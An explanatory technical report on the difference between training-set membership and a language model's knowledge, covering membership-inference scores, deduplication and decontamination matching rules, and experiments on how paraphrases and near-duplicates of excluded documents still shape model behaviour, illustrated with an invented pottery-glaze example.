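# Document membership and knowledge presence when hazardous content is paraphrased or nearly duplicated

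## Training-set membership and knowledge as two separate questions

Training-set membership is whether a document was in the collection used to train a language model, and knowledge is whether the trained model has learned the document's content. People confuse the two because a model usually learns something from training on documents that contain it. But a model can learn a document's content without being trained on that document, and training on a document doesn't guarantee that the model learns its content. The difference matters most for hazardous material, where a developer may say that it left certain documents out and outsiders may try to check this from the model's behaviour.

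To illustrate the distinction with a harmless invented example, suppose a potter's website has a page about a glaze called Tarn Blue. The page lists the ingredients and the firing temperature, and gives the fact a potter most needs: "Tarn Blue cracks unless the kiln cools slowly."

### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, software adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network) to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first and largest stage, pre-training, as exposure to billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

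The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model reads "Tarn Blue cracks unless the kiln cools" and gives "slowly" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At a probability of 0.01 it would be 4.61. For a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the average loss under a model with weights $\theta$ is

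$$L_\theta(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A low loss means that the model assigns the text high probability, which may be because the model trained on it or because the text is full of stock phrases.

Every training text adjusts the same weights. Training does not store documents separately or label a fact with the page it came from. The potter's page and a forum post with the same advice can both make the model more likely to recommend slow cooling, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone which of them influenced it.

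### Why developers remove text before training

Internet text includes material that developers do not want a model to pass on, such as technical detail about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can train the model to refuse questions about it, but the knowledge stays in the weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that people can still extract it with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat refusals) or by further training. Deleting the knowledge afterwards is also hard. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which describes experiments at Anthropic, gives this difficulty as a reason to filter the data first, since existing methods struggle to remove harmful content without damaging other abilities.

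Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. Their public claims about it differ. OpenAI's model card for an open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), said "we filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates and near-duplicates, not-safe-for-work content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to the future. A developer may exclude a list of particular documents (document exclusion) or try to remove everything on a subject (topic filtering). Only document exclusion lets a developer claim that a named page was left out, which an outsider could in principle try to test.

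### What each question is about

A text is a member if it was in the model's training data and a non-member otherwise. Membership is a fact about the dataset, so anyone who has the dataset can check it once they have decided when two texts count as the same. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, count a text as a member if it shares a run of *n* consecutive tokens with a training text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats near-duplicates of training texts as functionally members. The same page can be a member under one rule and a non-member under another, so a developer's claim to have excluded a text means little unless the developer states its matching rule.

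Knowledge presence is a fact about the model. The knowledge in a text is present if the model can supply or use the content when suitably asked, regardless of where it learned it. A correct answer is evidence of knowledge in the weights only if the prompt does not supply the content. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction with questions about invented facts. The original model, which had never trained on the facts, answered 4% of the questions correctly without the fact in the prompt and 91% with it.

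A model can also have the knowledge in a document without reproducing its text. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish verbatim memorization, where a model reproduces training text exactly, from factual memorization, where it has the content but puts it in other words. They note that models very often learn facts without memorizing any document that contains them.

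The risk of misuse depends on knowledge presence, because a person who wants to fire Tarn Blue gets the same help whether the model learned about slow cooling from the potter or from somebody on a forum. Checking a developer's statement that it left out the potter's page is a question of membership. A correct answer about cooling does not show that the statement is false, since the model could have learned it from the forum, and for the same reason the model may still give that answer if the statement is true.

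### Five ways for a text to resemble the page

The glaze fact can reach a model in texts that resemble the potter's page to very different degrees.

| Kind of text | Glaze version | What it shares with the page |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The whole page, copied unchanged to a supplier's website | All the wording |
| Near-duplicate | The same page with small edits: "Tarn Blue will crack unless the kiln cools slowly." | Most of the wording |
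| Paraphrase | "After firing Tarn Blue, bring the heat down gently, since a quick drop splits the surface." | The content, in different words |
| Translation | "Tarn Blue reißt, wenn der Ofen nicht langsam abkühlt." | The content, in another language |
| Fragment | "Our Tarn Blue bowls crack in the small kiln and never in the large one." | Part of the content |

Some papers call near-duplicates "fuzzy duplicates". Paraphrases and translations are semantic duplicates because they have the same meaning in different words. The fragment does not mention cooling, but it becomes informative when read with a second document, such as a catalogue that gives the cooling time as two hours for the small kiln and a full night for the large one.

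Different versions of the same content do not all teach a model equally well. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) found that seeing a fact in one language did little for a model's recall of it in another. In a small English–Arabic model, an exposure to a fact in the other language was worth 0.9% of an exposure in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

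### Membership scores

Outsiders seldom have a model's training data, but they may have the model, sometimes with the probabilities it gives to tokens. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The usual method computes a membership score for the text and classifies the text as a member if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest membership score is the negative average loss, $-L_\theta(x)$. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a higher score suggests membership. However, some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not the model trained on them. A page of stock phrases will have a low loss even in a model that never saw it, and a page of unusual glaze names may still have a high loss after the model has trained on it.

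A second model can correct for difficulty. The tester computes the loss of the same text under a reference model, ideally one that did not train on the text, and subtracts:

$$s(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L_\theta(x).$$

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, call this the reference ratio, because a difference between log probabilities is the log of a ratio. Terms vary. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) lists "Ratio" and "Difference" scores as separate baselines, and a tester can also divide one loss by the other. Suppose the Tarn Blue page has an average loss of 2.30 under the reference and 2.10 under the model being tested. The difference is 0.20 nats per token, so the model gives a typical token of the page about 22% more probability than the reference does. Dividing the model's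 loss by the reference's gives 0.91.

The best reference is a counterfactual model, trained in the same way on data without the text. Banaei and colleagues re-ran the final 50-billion-token pre-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and used the institute's own run as the counterfactual. In their re-run, they swapped in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. Among documents new to the model, a single exposure raised the average log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token relative to the partner left out, which makes a typical token about 2% more probable. This signal is small, and the raw ratio also reflects other effects. Scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted also gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that insertion added for such papers, apparently because the model had trained on so many similar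 ones. A model trained on a lot of text about ceramics could likewise score high on a page about glazes that was not in its training data.

### How to tell whether a score works

Testers evaluate a score on texts whose membership they already know. The most common summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If three member pages score 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 and three non-member pages score 0.03, 0.00 and −0.01, the member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

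Plain loss does badly by this measure. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew members and non-members from the same shuffled pre-training data, so that the two groups did not differ in topic or date, and loss reached an AUC of only about 0.51 on the Pythia family of open models. Loss can also perform poorly when the group averages clearly differ. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), members had an average loss of 1.962 and non-members 2.216, yet the AUC was 0.54 because the spread within each group was much larger than the gap between them. Using many reference models improves results, but only to a point. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used 128 of them per attack, and the AUC still stayed below 0.7 under typical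 training conditions.

AUC describes the ranking as a whole, but someone who wants to accuse a developer of training on a particular page needs to know how often such an accusation would be wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the test wrongly calls members, and the true-positive rate is the share of members it catches. To report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, the tester sets the threshold so that only one non-member in a hundred passes, then measures the share of members that pass. A score no better than chance would catch about 1% of members.

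The two measures can differ greatly for the same score. With their counterfactual model as the reference, Banaei and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Insertion had raised members' scores slightly as a group, but few scored clearly higher than the non-members. When members are rare, most of the pages flagged at this threshold would be false positives. Among 100,000 candidate pages of which 200 are members, the test would flag about 8 members and about 1,000 non-members. Claims about whole collections are easier to support, because small shifts add up across documents. In the same experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set, provided the tester had comparable non-members and a close reference.

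### Four things that may be true

The potter's page may or may not have been in the training set, and the model may or may not have the knowledge the page contains. That makes four possible cases, and which one is true doesn't depend on any membership score.

| The page | The slow-cooling fact | How it could come about | "We left the page out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | Present | The model trained on the page many times and tells potters to cool Tarn Blue slowly. | False |
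| In | Absent | The model saw the page once, early on. Asked why the bowls cracked, it blames a thick coat of glaze. | False |
| Out | Present | The developer removed the page, but a forum paraphrase stayed in and taught the fact. | True |
| Out | Absent | The developer removed the page, and nothing else in the data taught the fact. | True |

There is good evidence that a model can see a page in training without learning from it, especially if the page appears only once. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each encounter with a fact raises the probability the model assigns to it somewhat, and that later forgetting reduces the gain. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models both learn and forget facts during pre-training and recall frequent facts better.

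A trace of training on a fact can also remain after the model can no longer use the fact. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty invented facts one after another, then tested it on the earlier ones. In 54 cases where the training had simply repeated the fact, the model failed every question about it but kept a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's log-probability. A membership score might well detect such a trace. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on structured fact sheets about fictional events. The loss on the sheets fell almost to zero, but accuracy on questions about the events improved less than it did after training on more varied documents.

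The opposite mismatch, in which a page is left out of training but the model still knows its content, is the dangerous one when the subject is hazardous, because the developer's statement that the page was excluded is true but the misuse risk remains. In a harmless early example, Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 turned out to know some basic French, though OpenAI had trained it on English documents with occasional bits of French. In the Tarn Blue case, a model trained on enough text about other glazes that crack in a fast-cooling kiln could work out the advice without the forum post, and the person asking would get the same help.

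The table simplifies knowledge by treating it as either present or absent. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) questions whether learning a fact has a clear yes-or-no definition, and instead measures how recall changes with the number of encounters. *LMEnt* counts a fact as learned if the model answers at least one question about it correctly. A stricter test could require correct answers to every question. A model that can state that Tarn Blue needs slow cooling, but advises a potter in a hurry to open the kiln early, would pass *LMEnt*'s test but fail the stricter one.

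## How text matching decides that a document is absent

A developer who wants to leave the potter's page out of its training data must first find the page and any copies. The corpus (the whole collection of training text) may run to trillions of tokens, so the developer searches it with software, which needs a rule for when a passage counts as the page. If no passage meets the rule, the developer can report that the page is absent. Most rules in use compare wording, so they miss a good paraphrase.

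### Rules that compare wording

Exact match, the strictest rule, counts a text as present only if the corpus contains it character for character. Software can check this quickly by reducing each passage to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and comparing hashes. Changing one comma changes the hash, so developers often lower-case the text and strip punctuation first. The check still misses a page that a supplier copied and then lightly edited.

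Researchers call a run of $n$ consecutive tokens an n-gram. If $G_n(x)$ is the set of all n-grams in a text $x$, the rule that Liu and colleagues use counts $x$ as a member of a dataset $D$ when

$$G_n(x)\cap G_n(y)\neq\varnothing \quad\text{for some text } y \text{ in } D.$$

When $n$ is the length of the whole text, the rule amounts to exact match. When $n$ is small, unrelated texts also match, because people reuse short phrases. The potter's sentence "Tarn Blue cracks unless the kiln cools slowly" and its near-duplicate "Tarn Blue will crack unless the kiln cools slowly" share a run of five words, "unless the kiln cools slowly". If we count words as tokens, the two sentences match at $n=5$ but not at $n=6$.

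Jaccard similarity measures overlap as a proportion. For two texts with word sets $A$ and $B$, it is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

"The glaze cracks unless it cools slowly" has seven distinct words, and "Cool it gradually or the glaze will crack" has eight. They share "the", "glaze" and "it", which leaves 12 distinct words altogether, so their similarity is 3/12, or 0.25. If the software first reduced every word to its stem, "cracks" would match "crack" and "cools" would match "cool", and the similarity would rise to 5/10. Systems often compare sets of n-grams (runs of n words) instead, which takes account of word order. The two sentences share no run of three words, so their similarity is zero when n is 3.

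A difference in length can also lower the similarity score. Suppose the potter's page has 100 distinct words, and a supplier pastes all of it into a catalogue that then has 1,000. The similarity of the two documents is only 0.1, even though the catalogue contains the whole page.

Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take far too long, so developers estimate Jaccard similarity with a method called MinHash. A hash function turns each word into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same word. For each text, the software keeps only the smallest number. The two glaze sentences contain 12 distinct words, each equally likely to have the smallest number. The sentences have the same minimum only if that word is one of the three they share, so the chance of a match is 3/12, which is their Jaccard similarity. If the software uses 128 hash functions, the share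 that give matching minima estimates the similarity with a standard error of about 0.04. The software can then store 128 numbers for each document and compare only the documents that have some of them in common. The method misses even some near-duplicates, and many remain in SlimPajama, a public corpus whose makers cleaned it this way.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Liu and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer text to get a value from 0 to 1. Changing "cracks" to "crack" and inserting "will" turns the potter's sentence into its near-duplicate, so the distance is 2/9, counting in words.

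| Measure | Near-duplicate (the Tarn Blue pair) | Paraphrase (the pair about cooling "it") |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No |
| Longest shared run of words | 5 | 2 |
| Jaccard similarity, single words | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Jaccard similarity, three-word runs | 0.30 | 0 |
| Edit distance in words | 2 out of 9 | 8 out of 8 |

Turning the first glaze sentence into its paraphrase takes the maximum of eight edits, as many as turning it into an unrelated sentence of the same length.

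Lowering the similarity threshold doesn't solve this. "The glaze on it looks green" has nothing to do with cooling, but its Jaccard similarity to "The glaze cracks unless it cools slowly" is 0.30, higher than the paraphrase's 0.25. A developer who lowered the threshold enough to catch the paraphrase would also delete the unrelated sentence and much other writing about glazes.

### Searching by meaning

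Software can instead compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Two texts can be close without having the same content. A page that recommends cooling Tarn Blue quickly might well have an embedding very near that of the potter's page. A careful search therefore has a second step, in which a person or a language model reads the closest matches and judges them.

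Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo 2, for duplicates of benchmark questions. Benchmarks are the standard sets of problems that developers use to compare models. For each question, they retrieved the training texts with the closest embeddings and had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether a sample of the pairs were duplicates. Fewer than 1% of the pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with between 60% and 85% of those above 0.8.

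The judge made mistakes too. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand, and the judge recognized at least 96% of those in which both texts posed the same problem. It missed 30.4% of the pairs from the CodeForces benchmark in which the training text posed a more general problem that covered the test question. It also accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

The usual objection to embedding similarity is that it takes too much computation. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, dismisses it for trillions of tokens on those grounds. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% sample of its pre-training data, which took about two days on eight H100 processors. At that rate, embedding all the pre-training data would take the same processors around 200 days. That is a lot for a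 university group, but a large laboratory could manage it.

### The rules that developers disclose

Most of the matching rules that developers publish are for decontamination, the removal of benchmark questions from training data so that a model cannot score well just by having seen them. Spiesberger and colleagues collected the rules from nine model releases, and every method the developers named compared wording. DeepSeek searched for shared runs of 10 tokens for R1, OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3, and Anthropic used runs of 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for a shared run of 50 characters. Google mentioned a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but did not describe it. Developers may use other rules to exclude hazardous documents.

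To find documents that were new to OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of its training data for verbatim overlaps of at least 40 words and replaced 156 candidates that had one. They acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. A page that shared only a 20-word run with the data would count as new under their rule but as present under the GPT-3 rule.

A rule also works only if the developer applies it properly. Olmo 3's developers had decontaminated their data, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data used for the last stage of training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in the ZebraLogic benchmark. Even the simplest rule would have caught those copies. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

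### Deleting a text and training again

Liu and colleagues tested how removing text under an n-gram rule affects a model. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, at four sizes from about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave the models the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether they produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model correctly completed 151,598 of these 50-token sequences.

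The researchers deleted the sequences from the data and trained a new model of the same size from scratch. In the mildest version, they deleted only exact copies of the 50-token sequences. In stricter versions, they deleted every 50-token window of the data that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any sequence on the list. The percentages below are the shares of deleted sequences that the new model still completed word for word.

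| Parameters | Sequences deleted | Exact copies only | Any 20-token match | Any 10-token match | Any 5-token match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The new models could still reproduce about 40% of the deleted sequences after exact removal and about 1% after the strictest removal. The strictest version kept only 69% of the training tokens, while the 10-token version kept 98%, because so much ordinary text shares five tokens with something on a list that long. A developer with a short list of documents would lose much less training text.

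To find out why sequences survived, the researchers searched the original data for passages within 20 token edits of each sequence in a small random sample, and found near-duplicates every time. One sequence was the start of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which appears on other pages with small differences in punctuation or wording. Others came from templates, such as a surname website that repeats the same questions about every family.

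As the rule became stricter, fewer of the surviving sequences were texts of this kind and more were predictable patterns, such as the alphabet, multiplication tables and lists of consecutive dates. A model can finish a multiplication table without having seen that table before. To check this, the researchers gave the surviving sequences to models trained on other data, including the original GPT-2 XL. These models completed a larger share of the sequences that survived the stricter rules than of those that survived the looser ones. The researchers found no case in which a model produced a deleted passage without either a closely similar text in the data or an obvious pattern to follow.

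The 40% figure applies to sequences that a model could already reproduce, so it does not give the chance that any excluded document will come back. Models tend to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, and the openings of web pages are full of boilerplate. Text from an obscure page about a glaze would probably not have been among the sequences tested. But the experiment undermines a common assumption about machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something. Researchers usually treat a model retrained without the text as the ideal result, yet the retrained models here could still reproduce a good part of the removed text.

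Liu and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the training data can deliberately make a model recite a text, even when the added data shares no n-gram with that text. A developer's n-gram statistics therefore cannot rule out bad faith.

### Whether reciting a text proves membership

These results seem to contradict an argument that is common in research on copyright, where people want to know if a model trained on a particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, argue that a model which reproduces a long and distinctive passage must have stored it during training, since the passage could not have come from anywhere else. They gave models 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability of the exact next 50:

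$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The researchers counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%. Because $p$ is a product of 50 probabilities, a model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87% on (geometric) average to reach that threshold. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, reached it throughout some famous books. The researchers also used the model to generate almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, starting from the book's first few words.

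They also ran the test on a novel published after Llama's training data ended, with prompts of up to 800 tokens, to check whether positive results could arise by chance. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had even a trillionth of the probability that the threshold required. This is strong evidence that the positive results were not due to chance.

Part of the argument is true by definition. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes that a claim to have extracted training data is necessarily a claim that the data was in the training set. Liu and colleagues call the observable event a completion, and call it extraction only when someone has also shown that the text was a member. The rest of the argument is empirical, and the two sides are close on it. Every surviving sequence that Liu and colleagues examined had some source, and Liu's slides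 still describe completion as strong evidence of membership.

*Extracting books from production language models* and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* disagree mainly about what a member is. The first claims only that the text was in the training data in nearly the same words. The second counts a sequence as a member if the training data contains a sequence of the same length within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ requires an exact match. With a moderate tolerance, the Sixth Amendment passage is still a member after its exact copies are removed, because slightly different quotations of it remain in the data. It is then no longer surprising that the model can recite the passage.

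Liu and colleagues doubt that a better measure of distance is enough. They want a definition of membership that also accounts for how the data came about and what information went into preparing it, and Liu describes membership in terms of "regions" rather than "points". This may be closer to how models learn, but it would be hard to audit, and Liu concedes that such regions are hard to define. By contrast, a developer can search for every passage within ten edits of the potter's page and report the result. A fixed, public rule like this is more useful for checking a claim of exclusion, even though it will misclassify some texts.

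The near-verbatim definition has two limits. The first is that it does not identify the document a model learned from. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They could still extract text from four small areas of the book. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, that were very probably in Phi 4's training data from other sources. Similarly, a model could reproduce the Tarn Blue page after training only on the supplier's copy.

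The definition also does not cover paraphrases. If the tolerance were wide enough to count "Cool it gradually or the glaze will crack" as a version of the other glaze sentence, it would count any sentence of that length.

### How much the usual rules miss

Spiesberger and colleagues give the best measure so far of how much text with the same content gets past matching rules. Two of their benchmarks are MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems. They found at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems.

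In this study, a training text counts as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, so the term covers more than paraphrases and translations. In 63.2% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, the two problems were different but the same algorithm solves both. Another 9.9% were paraphrases and 1.6% were translations into another human language. For MBPP, the figures were 42.9%, 19.3% and 1.0%.

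The search also counted a question as duplicated if any one of its many candidate matches passed, so a small error rate in the judge could raise the totals noticeably. A second, stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs to reduce these errors. The researchers consider their totals lower bounds because they searched only 1% of the pre-training data and the first judge missed many real duplicates. The MBPP result is plausible because its exercises include finding the volume of a sphere and picking the even numbers out of a list, which appear in many tutorials.

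Published decontamination methods removed few of the confirmed pairs. The most effective was the 50-character rule from GPT-4, which removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.27% of the MBPP pairs. A combination of MinHash, with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, and 13-gram matching removed 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and none of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.57%, so a developer who applied every one would still have kept most of the duplicates. The rates may be low partly because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, which would have left the harder cases behind.

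A missed duplicate matters only if a model learns something from it. To test this, the researchers used MuSR, a set of murder mysteries where the model must identify the killer. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They then further trained (fine-tuned) three models on 10,000 examples, which included four rewritten versions of each mystery in one half of the benchmark. After ten passes through the data, the models improved on the other half, though they had not trained on any version of those mysteries.

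| Model | Accuracy on held-out mysteries after clean fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with rewritten duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

Similarity of subject does not seem to explain these gains of 10 to 11 percentage points. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the mysteries raised its accuracy on the other half from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and rewritten duplicates worked as well as exact ones. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicate training texts with the closest embeddings left accuracy between 65% and 69%.

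MuSR gave the clearest result of the three benchmarks tested. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewritten duplicates barely helped, and one kind of rewriting lowered accuracy by more than eight points. The "natural" dose is also an extrapolation, since it came from MBPP and the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Because every mystery in the first half had four versions, duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning set. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model with clean data getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

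These results come from benchmark tasks, so the percentages should not be applied to hazardous texts. Detailed hazardous instructions are presumably much rarer online than simple programming exercises. The fine-tuning also taught the models to solve a type of puzzle, which is different from learning a particular fact, though models can learn facts from paraphrases too. The matching rules have the same weakness with hazardous texts, because they compare characters and tokens the same way whatever the subject. If somebody on a forum explains the contents of an excluded document in their own words, a search for shared runs of 13 tokens will normally miss the post. To find it, the developer would need to search by meaning or run a classifier that flags everything on the subject.

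## How near-duplicates raise the membership score of an excluded document

Suppose the developer has deleted the potter's page and every exact copy of it, but a few lightly edited copies remain on suppliers' websites and the model trains on those. The page is a non-member under the developer's rule. Its membership score will still be higher than if the developer had deleted the edited copies too, because the score depends on the probability the model assigns to the page's wording, and the edited copies contain most of that wording. If the rise is large enough, a tester will wrongly conclude that the developer trained on the page.

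### What an edited copy does to the page's loss

One edited copy contains the sentence "Tarn Blue will crack unless the kiln cools slowly." Training on it makes "slowly" more probable after "Tarn Blue will crack unless the kiln cools". The potter's page has nearly the same wording, "Tarn Blue cracks unless the kiln cools slowly", and a model that has learned to predict a word in one context will usually predict it in a very similar one. If the probability of "slowly" in the potter's sentence rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss on that word falls by 0.69 nats, and the average loss over the sentence's eight words falls by almost 0.09 nats.

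Training on the edited copy makes some words in the original less probable. For example, it raises the probability of "will" after "Tarn Blue", which leaves less for "cracks". But a lightly edited copy of a long page matches the original at nearly every word, so the increases in probability should outweigh the decreases.

Comparing the model's loss with a reference model's would cancel this effect only if the reference had trained on the same edited copies, and a tester seldom knows what those copies are. If the reference trained on none of them, its loss on the excluded document does not fall, and the score includes the full drop in the model's loss.

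### Near-duplicates measured in exact copies

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-duplicate adds to the memorization of a text. They used canaries, artificial texts planted in training data so that researchers know which ones a model has seen. They generated 200 canaries of 100 tokens each with Llama 2 7B and chose the members by coin flip. For each member, they inserted the canary and nine near-duplicates of it at random places in a public-domain book; for non-members, they inserted nothing. They then further pre-trained an existing model on 100 such books, about 8.8 million tokens, for a single pass. They scored each canary's membership by dividing its loss under the trained model by its loss under Llama 2, and computed the AUC of that score.

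An AUC is hard to interpret by itself, so they repeated the training with exact copies of the canaries, varying the number from one to ten. This let them look up how many exact copies would give the same AUC as a set of near-duplicates. They call that number $\nu_{\text{eq}}$. With $n_{\text{dup}}$ texts in the set, including the canary itself, the exact duplicate equivalent of one near-duplicate is

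$$\rho=\frac{\nu_{\text{eq}}-1}{n_{\text{dup}}-1}.$$

In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model from EleutherAI, a set of ten texts had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies of the canary. The set contained the canary itself and nine near-duplicates, each with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced. The near-duplicates therefore had the effect of 5.36 copies, or 0.60 copies each, which is the value of ρ. The average ρ over five runs was 0.65.

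| Tokens replaced in each near-duplicate | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ten exact copies) | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 100 (effectively one exact copy) | 0.612 | 0 |

The other three models were Gemma-2B from Google, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Llama-3.2-1B from Meta. Across all four, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 with 10% of the tokens replaced and between 0.13 and 0.19 with half of them replaced. ρ changed little with the learning rate or the choice of membership score. It is a relative measure, so a high value does not mean that a test will work. The smallest GPT-Neo model had an AUC of only 0.61 after ten exact copies, while the largest had an AUC close to 1.

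If their effects add up, twenty near-duplicates with a ρ of 0.65 have the same effect as thirteen exact copies. A developer who deleted every exact copy of a page but left those twenty would still leave the equivalent of thirteen copies, even though a search for exact copies would find none. This assumes that the twentieth near-duplicate adds as much as the first, which the researchers did not test because they averaged over nine near-duplicates.

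Other kinds of editing had similar effects. When the researchers cut each canary into runs of 20 tokens and put one random token between the runs, ρ was 0.83. With ten random tokens between runs, it was still 0.70. Scattering the same runs separately through the training data gave 0.48, so the model must have been connecting the runs across the random tokens. Changing the order of the tokens lowered ρ more. Reversing the relative order of 10% of the token pairs cut it to about 0.53. But when runs of ten tokens were kept intact and half of all pairs were reversed, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the runs were scattered.

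The near-duplicates also made the models better at reproducing the canaries from their opening tokens. This fits the finding by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues that retrained models could complete passages the researchers had deleted.

### Shared words count for more than shared meaning

With 10 tokens replaced, ρ was 0.65 when the new tokens were plausible in context and 0.54 when they were random. With 15 plausible replacements, ρ was 0.52. Switching the 10 replacements from plausible to random tokens lowered ρ slightly less (by 0.11) than replacing five more tokens with plausible ones (0.13).

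Paraphrases raised the membership score less than lightly edited copies did. The researchers had three language models each write nine paraphrases of every canary, and measured how many of the canary's four-token sequences remained in the paraphrases.

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Four-token runs shared with the canary | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
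| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original's wording added more to its membership score. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorization follows shared tokens much more than shared meaning, but they do not rule out some effect of meaning. One of their comparisons suggests there may be one. Canaries with 25 tokens replaced at random had a lower ρ (0.29) than the GPT-4o paraphrases, even though they shared more four-token runs with the original (32.8). The study also used small models and introduced the canaries in continued training instead of a full pre-training run, so meaning might matter more for a larger model trained from scratch.

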